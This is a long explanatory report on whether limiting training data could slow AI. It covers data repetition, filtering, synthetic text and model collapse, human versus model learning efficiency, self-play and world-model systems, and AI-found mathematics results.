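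In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a further, smaller saving in text. Alongside each normal text, they trained the model on a copy with random words hidden, which makes it harder for the model to recognise a passage and recite the rest. When added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as using 1.3 times as much text. The gain held for five model sizes, up to 1.4 billion parameters, but with no more than 400 million unique tokens.

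When Xu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a fixed dataset, having less text hurt larger models more. The Chinchilla formula can't capture this because it has separate penalties for small model size and limited data. The sevenfold limit on how far size can replace data is therefore less reliable when a developer has to reuse the same text many times.

### Filtering less

Developers could also respond to a shortage by using text they now filter out. Mohri and colleagues compared a random sample of Common Crawl, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1 percent of the text and the loosest about half. The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had enough parameters and made enough passes over the data.

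Large models even benefited from some junk. When the team added web documents with their words in random order, models with 330 million parameters performed better than without them. A scrambled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words are related. A large model can apparently learn the little that such material offers without confusing it with normal prose. False statements that look like good text would still do harm, but the researchers found few of them in a brief check of Common Crawl.

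From experiments with up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on what one common filter keeps, but only with about 10³⁰ operations of compute, around a thousand times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that amount in a little over four years. This is a long extrapolation, and the team tested only dense models. Still, Jha and colleagues found something similar in small models, where one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over strictly filtered text, although they suspect that a compromise would beat both.

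The amount of usable text therefore grows with compute. Strict filtering makes sense for a developer that lacks the compute to train on everything, but it also creates part of the shortage.

### Making new text from old

Developers can also have models write additional training text. If a stronger model does the writing, the weaker one learns quickly, but its progress stalls as it approaches its teacher. That is no use to a company whose model is already the best. Yang and colleagues designed a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining that needs no stronger teacher:

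1. A program searches the training set for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and computer code that implements it.
2. The developer takes a model already trained on the set and trains it further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. The resulting "synthesiser" writes new documents based on ones drawn at random from the training set. The developer then trains a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

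Given a forum post about San Diego coffee houses, for example, the synthesiser wrote an essay on espresso machines. The new documents give the model practice with connections between documents, though they can't contain new facts about the world, except by luck. Ordinary pre-training largely misses these connections because it treats each document separately. The researchers see the method as compensating for a weakness of transformers, which can learn "A is B" from a text without learning "B is A".

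To test the method, Yang and colleagues gave models 50 billion tokens of real text and enough compute to process 1 trillion. One model trained on the real text repeated 20 times, another on a mixture of real and synthetic text, and a third, for comparison, on far more real text. With 6 billion parameters, the first averaged 58.3 percent on a set of question-answering tests. In the 2026 version of the paper, synthetic text added 1.3 points to that score and the extra real text added 2.3. The researchers therefore say their method achieves up to about 60 percent of the gain from having 20 times more unique data. With 3 billion parameters, the share was a little under half.

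The headline figure is somewhat generous. The team had only 482 billion tokens of real text, so the comparison model in the larger tests had about ten times as much unique data, not 20 times, though a smaller test suggested that going through text twice made almost no difference. The differences in test scores are small and noisy, and on two of the three measures of text prediction, synthetic text gave the larger model only about a quarter of the benefit of more real text. The comparison also held the final training run constant but left out the compute needed to train the synthesiser and generate the documents.

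In the smallest experiment, an automated checker found factual errors in 15.1 percent of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8 percent of real ones. The rate fell to 8.7 percent when the synthesiser had five times as much real text to learn from. The models still improved overall, but a developer would have good reason to check synthetic text before relying on it for facts.

### Model collapse

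The standard objection to synthetic text is that models trained on other models' output get steadily worse, a process known as model collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) traces the term to work from 2023, which warned that models inevitably degrade if each generation learns only from synthetic data.

To see why, suppose a "model" only estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements. Its estimate will be slightly off. If a second model learns from 1,000 heights generated by the first, its estimate includes the first model's error plus its own. After ten generations, the variance of the error is ten times what it was after one, and it keeps growing.

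If each generation learns from all the data so far, including the original measurements, the variance stays bounded. The second batch makes up half the data, so it adds only a quarter as much variance as the first. The third makes up a third of the data and adds a ninth as much, and so on. The total approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original variance, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway* extends this result to a wide range of statistical models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) also concludes that adding synthetic data to real data, instead of replacing it, avoids collapse.

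*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It proves, for simplified models, that mixing synthetic data with real data generally does lasting damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more. But it holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer that has run out of real text is instead choosing between repeating that text and adding synthetic text, and adding synthetic text worked better in the experiments by Kim and by Yang. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that the outcome depends on whether synthetic data replaces real data or accumulates alongside it.

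Collapse is therefore a danger for a developer that discards its human text and repeatedly trains new models on unchecked output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists keeping enough real data in the mix among the main protections. But avoiding collapse doesn't in itself improve a model, since a variance of 1.64 is still worse than 1. To improve a model, synthetic text has to bring out something that ordinary training missed, such as links between documents or the combined judgement of an ensemble. Some synthetic text, such as mathematics and code, can also be checked independently of the model.

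AI-written text on the web is harder to control, because a developer collecting new pages may not know which are synthetic. Archives from before 2023 contain very little AI-written text, and anyone who has copies of those archives can keep using them.

### What a shortage costs

Dense models should perform almost as well after losing up to three quarters of their training text, since four passes over the remainder are almost as good as one pass over the full amount. Mixture-of-experts models can lose less text before their performance suffers. A group trying to slow AI by withholding text would probably have to withhold most of what developers use to have a serious effect.

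Beyond that point, the compute needed rises steeply. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the best single model matched the standard recipe with 2.09 times less text. Raising the saving to 3.75 times took about ten times the compute, because the team trained five models and, on its usual settings, gave each twice as many passes through the data. Even the single-model recipe needs too much compute to use at the frontier for now. It used a model 140 times larger than the Chinchilla rule would suggest and eight passes through the data. Doing the same with DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens would take almost 4 × 10²⁹ operations, over 350 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. A developer could use much less compute than that and still get part of the benefit, but nobody has measured how much at this scale.

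If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, needing ten times as much compute amounts to a delay of about 17 months. The delay could be longer, because extra chips can't always shorten a training run. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that repeated data calls for smaller batches, so the model processes less text between adjustments to its parameters. These adjustments have to happen one after another, so smaller batches leave less work to share among chips. But a shortage of text mainly affects pre-training, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to OpenAI's later o3 to reinforcement learning.

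More compute can make up for missing text only up to a point. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, ever larger models could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute under normal scaling, and then almost nothing more. Kim and colleagues' recipes also have limits, though lower ones than standard training. Past those limits, a developer would need a better method or a different source of data.

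## The human learner

A better learning method exists, at least in brains. People become generally competent with a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model, so general intelligence can't require vast amounts of text in principle. It is harder to tell whether it requires vast amounts of data of some kind, because people also learn from their senses and are born with a good deal built in.

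### How much language a person takes in

The usual estimate is that a child hears 100 million words by about age 12, the figure in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026). This is probably on the high side. The research behind it, by Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), covered children up to age four, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a simple extrapolation gives only tens of millions. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) counted more directly, using cameras and microphones in family homes for most of a baby's first 1,000 days. Their transcripts for eight children contained 6 to 27 million words each. Over the median recording of 960 days, that is roughly 2 to 10 million words a year, or 30 to 120 million by age 12 if the rate stayed the same.

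According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 300 trillion has seen 1.5 million times as many. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, give figures that imply a gap of 10,000 to a million times. The LessWrong post describes the gap as "four orders of magnitude", but its own figures (100 million words against tens of trillions of tokens) imply at least five.

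Children also master language well before they have heard 100 million words. Toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million, according to Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, cited in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). By age five, after about 50 million, they process grammar much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The table compares these amounts with the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4, counting each token as three quarters of a word.

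| Stage | Tokens so far | DeepSeek-V4's training data as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to use sentences | 13–40 million | 800,000–2.5 million |
| Five-year-old with adult-like grammar | 67 million | 500,000 |
| 12-year-old | 133 million | 250,000 |
| Adult | 200 million | 165,000 |

These ratios compare the total amount of text a model and a child receive, but the two don't learn the same things. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law and organic chemistry, which no 12-year-old can, and some of the extra text is needed for that breadth. A fair test of efficiency has to either compare how much practice a person and a model need to learn the same new skill, or train a model on only as much text as a child gets.

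### Learning one more skill

A June 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that trained models don't pick up new skills as easily as educated adults do. An educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 different professors, while a model needs work from hundreds of experts. If the trillions of tokens in pre-training only gave a model what evolution gave people, the trained model should learn further skills about as easily as an educated adult.

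The essay's explanation starts with reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. On an unfamiliar kind of task the model may never do so, in which case the developer first has to pay experts to write solutions for it to imitate. Even then, GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

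This is the best argument that the gap is real, but there is little evidence for it. The essay cites job advertisements from data companies, including one for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files. Advertisements show how many examples developers find it profitable to buy, which may be far more than a model needs.

The LessWrong post gives contrary examples. A frontier model that sees one example of a new notation will often use it correctly, and it can work with an unfamiliar software interface after reading the manual once. This is called in-context learning. It is as fast as any human learning, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model has to read the manual again next time. Current models therefore adapt quickly within a session but are slow to acquire lasting expertise. People do both with the same brain, and the essay's criticism is about lasting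 expertise.

### What people bring to a task

A person who tries something new already knows a lot about the world. The LessWrong post makes this its main explanation of the gap, and its best evidence is an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) with a simple platform game. First-time players of such a game assume that they control the human-shaped figure, that falling is bad, that ladders are for climbing and that keys open doors. To remove these clues, the researchers made separate versions of the game in which they replaced meaningful objects with plain blocks, added distracting blocks, hid which surfaces a player could stand on, made similar things look different, or turned the game on its side.

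Most of the changes slowed people down considerably. Masking all the main visual clues about objects at once raised the time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Losing most of these clues had little effect on a reinforcement learning program tested on a smaller version of the game, because it had never used them. Much of the players' apparent speed at learning came from knowledge they already had.

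The experiment can't show where that knowledge came from. If the players got it from 20 years of looking at objects and falling, it counts as training data. If they inherited it, it had to fit in the genome, which is small. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and so carries two bits, which makes about 0.75 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes at half a byte each, so evolution can't have passed down anything like a trained network. The essay suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, while the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

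Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, thinks inheritance matters more. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, he says that today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart", whereas people are intelligent from the start, beginning with simple things. A compact set of built-in ideas about objects and other people could fit in a small genome.

Inborn drives such as hunger and curiosity would also take up little room. Some early game-playing programs failed badly at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. According to the LessWrong post, a later program, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari collection, helped by a built-in reward for novelty. But curiosity is easy to program, so if it explained most of the gap, developers would probably have closed more of it by now.

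Developers can also give a model useful expectations without using any human data. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work the post describes, first trained a language model on grids of cells that changed according to hidden, randomly chosen rules. To predict the next state, the model had to infer the rule. After only about 160 million tokens, it learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model without this training, and the grids prepared it better than ten times as much web text did. This is a striking gain from meaningless patterns, but a factor of 1.6 is very small compared with a factor of 165,000.

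### What the senses add

A child learns the word "zebra" when somebody points at a striped animal, not from other words. The child can already tell animals from backgrounds and only has to attach a label. So perhaps the senses supply the missing data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much data through sight as a large text dataset contains.

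The LessWrong post corrects this downwards. LeCun assumed that each fibre in the optic nerve carries 10 bytes a second, whereas an estimate based on measurements of guinea-pig retinas is about 10 bits. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the post counts the second eye as adding only a fifth. The total is:

1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million waking seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12

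A dataset of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this estimate, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much data through the eyes as a frontier model gets from text, so people do not learn from less data than models do.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives a much lower estimate of everything a person senses by adulthood, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is hundreds of times less than the text used to train a frontier model. Spread over about 355 million waking seconds, 100 billion tokens is 280 a second, while the retina figure, converted at 4 bits per token, is 3 million a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000 because they treat repetition differently. Someone who looks at a kitchen wall for a minute receives millions of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. The LessWrong post acknowledges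 that its figure includes much repetition of this kind, and nobody has a reliable way to subtract it.

Comparing people with and without sight or hearing avoids the counting problem. In a reply to the post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, wrote that deafblind people and people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. He recalls that vision makes up over 99 percent of the data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together over 99.5 percent, though he hasn't checked the numbers and says that how to calculate them is controversial. If people's intelligence depended on abundant sensory data, losing nearly all of it should reduce their intelligence far more. Byrnes also points out that a fair comparison with frontier models would have to count the images they train on.

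This is strong evidence against the idea that the volume of sensory data explains human learning, but weaker evidence against the idea that some experience of the world is essential. Deafblind people still touch things, move about and deal with other people who respond to them. Caroline Rowland, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, thinks children's advantage lies here, because they "seek out experiences" and adjust to what happens. A child who wants to know what a thing does can pick it up, whereas a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next, even if it has already learned what that text contains.

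### The size of the brain

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain may be equivalent to a very large model. The LessWrong post puts the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The post argues that brains evolved under the opposite constraints to those AI developers faced. An animal can experience only so much in a lifetime, so it was an advantage to have a big brain that learned more from each experience. Developers had plenty of text and needed models that were cheap to run.

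The reasoning is sound, but size can't explain much of the gap if the brain follows anything like the Chinchilla formula, under which even an infinitely large model would need only about seven times less data. The brain's parameter count is also a guess. One study needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a single nerve cell, which would give the brain far more parameters than its synapse count suggests. Byrnes responds to this kind of evidence by pointing out that a complete physical description of a transistor takes 22 parameters, even though only its on or off state matters for the computation.

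Byrnes thinks the story of the brain as an enormous language model is wrong, though he accepts that it "hangs together". Brains keep learning throughout life, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He also rejects the related explanation that people learn more from each experience by replaying it in their heads, as some programs do with learned models of their surroundings. A person replaying a memory isn't paying attention to anything new, so replay takes waking time away from fresh experience and can't multiply a person's total data the way extra computing time multiplies a program's.

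### Models with a child's share of words

The cleanest way to compare methods is to give a model no more text than a child gets. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. Its third edition also limited models to about ten passes over the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

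The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Individual people score about 0.9. The best BabyLM entry that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. The higher score is close to human level, and 100 million words is a few millionths of the text in a frontier dataset.

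Small models still struggle with harder grammar. Bazin and colleagues report that a small GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples alone. It did barely better than guessing on forming questions, and training on 50 million words, about as many as a five-year-old has heard, didn't help. They conclude that high scores on all the constructions still take "inhuman amounts of data". Wilcox and other organisers of the challenge (2025) are more positive. They say the first edition showed that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-scale dataset, although not yet in a way that resembles human learning. The two assessments differ mainly in which constructions they count.

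Limiting a language model's training data to 100 million words hurts its knowledge of the world much more than its grammar. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the best entry at the time on the 100-million-word leaderboard scored 59.54 percent on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing scores 50 percent. A child can learn that cups fall by dropping them, but a model trained only on text has to infer this from sentences, and 100 million words evidently don't contain enough relevant sentences. This suggests that a large part of the trillions of tokens used to train a frontier model goes toward teaching it facts and common sense rather than language itself.

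In-context learning is also missing. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test models by asking them questions directly, without further training for each test, but concluded that such small datasets don't reliably produce this ability. They cite earlier work which found that the parts of the network responsible for it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times what a person takes in by adulthood. The quick learning praised in the LessWrong post is real in frontier models, but current methods need more than a lifetime of language to produce it.

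The challenge has also tried out several explanations of how children do so well:

- **Simple language first.** Many teams have sorted the text from easy to hard, as parents roughly do. This hasn't consistently helped. Nor has training on speech to children: GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of it scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on Wikipedia.
- **Pictures.** A separate contest lets models learn from images with captions. The strongest model there averaged 55.8 on the language tests, against 63.0 for the best text-only model, and no entry in 2024 or 2025 beat the organisers' own baselines.
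- **Feedback.** In 2025, models could learn from a larger model acting as a teacher. The winner wrote endings to stories and received marks for coherence and creativity. It averaged 54.4, also well below the best model that just read.

These results are all weak evidence against the importance of the senses or conversation. The picture contest attracted only one entry in 2025, and captioned photographs from the web are a poor substitute for a child's experience. The results do show that nobody has found an easy way to use the senses or conversation to build better models. The 2026 edition added Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) describes a new competition on learning from language and vision together.

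### Learning from one child's life

News reports in August 2026 that babies learn language better than AI, including the one by Wilkins, came from an MIT Technology Review feature based on interviews with researchers, not from a single new study. Frank told the magazine that a GPT-2 model trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". GPT-2 dates from 2019, so Frank was judging ordinary training with an old model. The best BabyLM entries do better.

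Feng and Frank trained 144 small models on transcripts of recordings from 16 children's homes, using 100,000 words for each model. Every child's models predicted speech from that child's home better than speech from the others. About 95 percent of this advantage came from words that were not in the training text, such as names and household terms, which made up only 6 percent of the test. A far simpler program that only counts short sequences of words produced nearly the same pattern of similarities between homes. With so little text, the networks had apparently learned the vocabulary and habits of one household and not much more general. But 100,000 words is at most a hundredth of what a toddler hears before speaking in sentences, so the result doesn't show much about what a model could do with a whole childhood of speech.

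Raviv and colleagues came closer to covering a whole childhood with their First 1,000 Days project, part of the work behind the magazine feature. They trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children, in the order the child heard it and with no built-in knowledge of sounds or words. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over some speech from earlier days. Each model discovered units that matched the sounds of English, then learned thousands of words at close to the child's pace.

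That is good evidence that everyday speech contains enough information for a learner to find the words in it, but it doesn't show that the model understood them. A word counted as learned for the model once its sequence of sounds became predictable, whereas the parents reported which words their children understood or said. Matching a two-year-old's vocabulary list in this way is far short of having a two-year-old's abilities. The team also replaced the noisy recordings with clean computer-generated speech, which made the job easier.

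### A missing method

Byrnes takes people's efficient learning as a sign that researchers have yet to discover the brain's learning algorithm, which he expects to be far better than today's algorithms. He guesses that human-level AGI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", the graphics chip in a home computer, even to train from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little data it needs.

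Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same gap and concludes that AGI is not near, because nobody knows how to close it. The LessWrong post at first presented Bouchard's and Byrnes's views as nearly opposite, but its author changed the wording after Byrnes objected that they were quite compatible. Bouchard and Byrnes both believe that something fundamental is missing, but they differ over how worrying that is. The gap can't settle their disagreement, because we can't infer how long a better method will take to find from the fact that one exists. Another commenter added that a working prototype might reach frontier scale within a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did during 2025.

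The post itself rejects both conclusions. It argues that prior knowledge, the senses and brain size explain most of the gap, and that developers can close much of the rest with known techniques that use more computing on each example. It also points out that a model 100 times less efficient than a person could still automate a great deal of work, because extra copies are cheap to run. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but on the Chinchilla formula brain size accounts for a factor of about seven at most, and evidence from blind and deafblind people counts against the senses as an explanation, so a large part of the gap remains unexplained.

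The main risk to any plan to slow AI by restricting data is that someone will discover a method that learns as efficiently as a person. An AI built with it could train on a few thousand books and some conversation, which no government could keep from a developer.

Investors are already paying researchers to look for such a method. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that estimates people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, has raised $180 million, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It is considering replacements for gradient descent, the procedure that nearly all neural networks use to adjust their parameters. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion for Core Automation, which aims to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. These sums are not evidence that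 the problem will be solved. Even if Core Automation met its target, a model like DeepSeek-V4 would need 330 billion tokens, about 1,650 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

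## Systems that generate their own training data

A system can also reduce its need for human data by producing its own. Game-playing programs were the first to do this well. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from databases of human Go games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself (self-play). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then describes AlphaZero, a program that extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

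### AlphaZero

AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeated the same steps:

1. Before each move, the program simulated 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rated highly.
2. It played both sides in this way until the game ended, and the rules determined the winner.
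3. Training shifted the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimates towards the actual result.
4. The improved network played the next games.

AlphaZero chose each move after 800 simulations. These moves were usually better than the network's first choices, so the network could improve by learning from them. The rules of the game also determined the result, independently of the network's own evaluations. A language model trained on its own unchecked text has neither advantage, which is why it risks model collapse when AlphaZero did not.

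AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate these games as training data, and 64 newer ones to train the network. Through self-play, it discovered all 12 of the openings most popular with human players. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the other 72.

### Human data and total experience

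AlphaZero can be cited as evidence that AI needs no data or that it needs an enormous amount, depending on whether one counts the games it played against itself. It learned from no human games, but it played around 240 times as many games as a person who played ten a day for 50 years, which comes to about 180,000.

A system can also use large amounts of both human data and data it generates itself. According to the LessWrong post on sample efficiency, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, first imitated about 18 years' worth of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. Someone who controlled the recordings of human games could have withheld only those.

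### Learning a model of the world

AlphaZero had the rules of its games, so it could simulate them exactly. Most tasks don't have rules that a program can run, but a system can learn to predict the results of each action. A network that makes these predictions is called a world model, and researchers describe practice inside one as imagined.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns a separate world model for each Atari game it plays. One network compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers will change after a given action and how many points the action will earn. Before acting, the program uses these predictions to search through possible actions and pick the most promising. It then takes that action in the real game and records the outcome. Training corrects the predictions against the recordings and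 teaches the program to favour the actions that its searches rated highest. The program also repeatedly goes back over old recordings with its latest model, so it can learn more from the same few minutes of play.

Wang and colleagues tested the program on 26 games, with about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. The average overstates its typical performance because a few scores were very high, including almost 14 in Breakout. The program beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Private Eye it got 99.8 points, compared with 69,571 for the human player, and in Freeway it got none.

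Both are games in which a player has to do a lot before scoring. If the program never reaches a reward, its world model has no example of a reward to learn from, so practising inside the model can't help. The failure isn't inevitable, though, since the earlier version of EfficientZero scored 21.8 in Freeway, not far below the human score of 29.6.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed live practice altogether. Their system, Dreamer 4, had to find diamonds in Minecraft, which requires gathering materials and making progressively better tools first. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

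Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of play recorded by paid players. It first learned to predict the next frames of video from the previous ones and the player's actions. Next, it learned to predict what a player with a particular goal, such as making a pickaxe, would do and when the player would achieve it. Finally, it started from moments in the recordings and generated what would follow if it chose the actions itself. It scored this generated play with its own predictions of success, and reinforcement learning strengthened the actions that led to better scores.

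The researchers then let it play 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent, or about seven games. It was the first system to find diamonds without practicing in the real game. An agent that only imitated the recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games, even though it was built on Google's Gemma 3, a model that had trained on far more data.

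Dreamer 4 still needed 2,541 hours of data from people, which is about 15 months of full-time work. But most of it could have been plain video, because the world model predicted the effects of actions almost as well when the researchers kept the mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours. A developer might therefore train a world model mostly on ordinary web video and pay for only a small amount of video labelled with actions.

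An earlier version, DreamerV3, learned to find diamonds without human recordings, but it had to practise in the game itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports 100 million steps of practice, about 4,000 times the number of actions an experienced player needs to find one diamond. Dreamer 4 replaced that practice with recordings of people who already knew how to play.

| System | Human data | Practice in the real game | Result |
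|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | None | 44 million games | Beat a champion program |
| AlphaStar | 18 years of games | 13,300 years | Grandmaster level |
| DreamerV3, Minecraft | None | 100 million steps | Found diamonds |
| EfficientZero V2, Atari | None | 2 hours per game | Beat the human score in 15 of 26 games |
| Dreamer 4, Minecraft | 2,541 hours of play | None | Found diamonds in 0.7 percent of games |

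### Whether imagined experience counts

Byrnes thinks the total should include imagined practice. Suppose follow-up work showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules, and could have played the other 40 million or so "in its head". Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games central to understanding how AlphaZero works.

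He is right if the question is whether these programs learn as efficiently as people. EfficientZero V2 gets two hours of play and a huge number of simulated moves, but comparing it with a person who has played for two hours ignores the simulated moves. Its score is therefore poor evidence that the gap between brains and AI has closed.

The objection matters much less to whether someone could slow AI by withholding data. Byrnes himself accepts that such techniques are useful to a developer with "lots of compute but strictly limited data", which is the position a data embargo would create. Outsiders cannot withhold games that a company's own computers generate. But the company has to pay for the computing, and its world model has to be accurate enough for the practice to carry over to the real task.

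### Turning compute into data

Language models can generate useful data in a simpler way if a program can check their answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each of the model's attempts at a problem. It might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or run a set of tests on a piece of software.

The GRPO algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same problem by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success counts as +1.73 and each failure as −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from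 that problem.

This usually doesn't involve a learned world model. According to the LessWrong post, AI companies have concentrated on tasks where running the real check takes less compute than predicting its result with a model. For example, running a short program takes much less compute than predicting its output with a large neural network.

The method can produce enormous amounts of text from a modest human contribution. A million problems, with 1,000 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would yield 10 trillion tokens, almost a third as many as in DeepSeek-V4's training set. But these tokens add much less new information than the same amount of human writing, because the model wrote them itself and each pass-or-fail verdict adds at most one bit. The billion verdicts would add at most 125 megabytes, although that information can be very valuable if it identifies which of the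 model's methods work.

Since the method needs occasional successes, it also depends on pre-training. An untrained network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Pre-training on human text makes success common enough for the method to start working. AlphaZero didn't have this problem, because even two players moving at random eventually finish a game, often with a winner.

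### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics is the best test of how far a system can go beyond its human examples, because a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports major AI-driven results in every area of mathematics.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in July 2026 and credited to Anthropic's model Claude Fable, is one of the easiest results to check. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. As Terence Tao sets out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number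 everywhere, the map never sends two points to the same place and another map of the same kind can reverse it.

Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the announcement, which contains the whole counterexample. If w stands for 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to:

- first coordinate: w³z + y²w(3w + 1)
- second coordinate: y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(3w + 1)
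- third coordinate: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirms the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The example disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions but, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* explains, leaves the two-dimensional case open.

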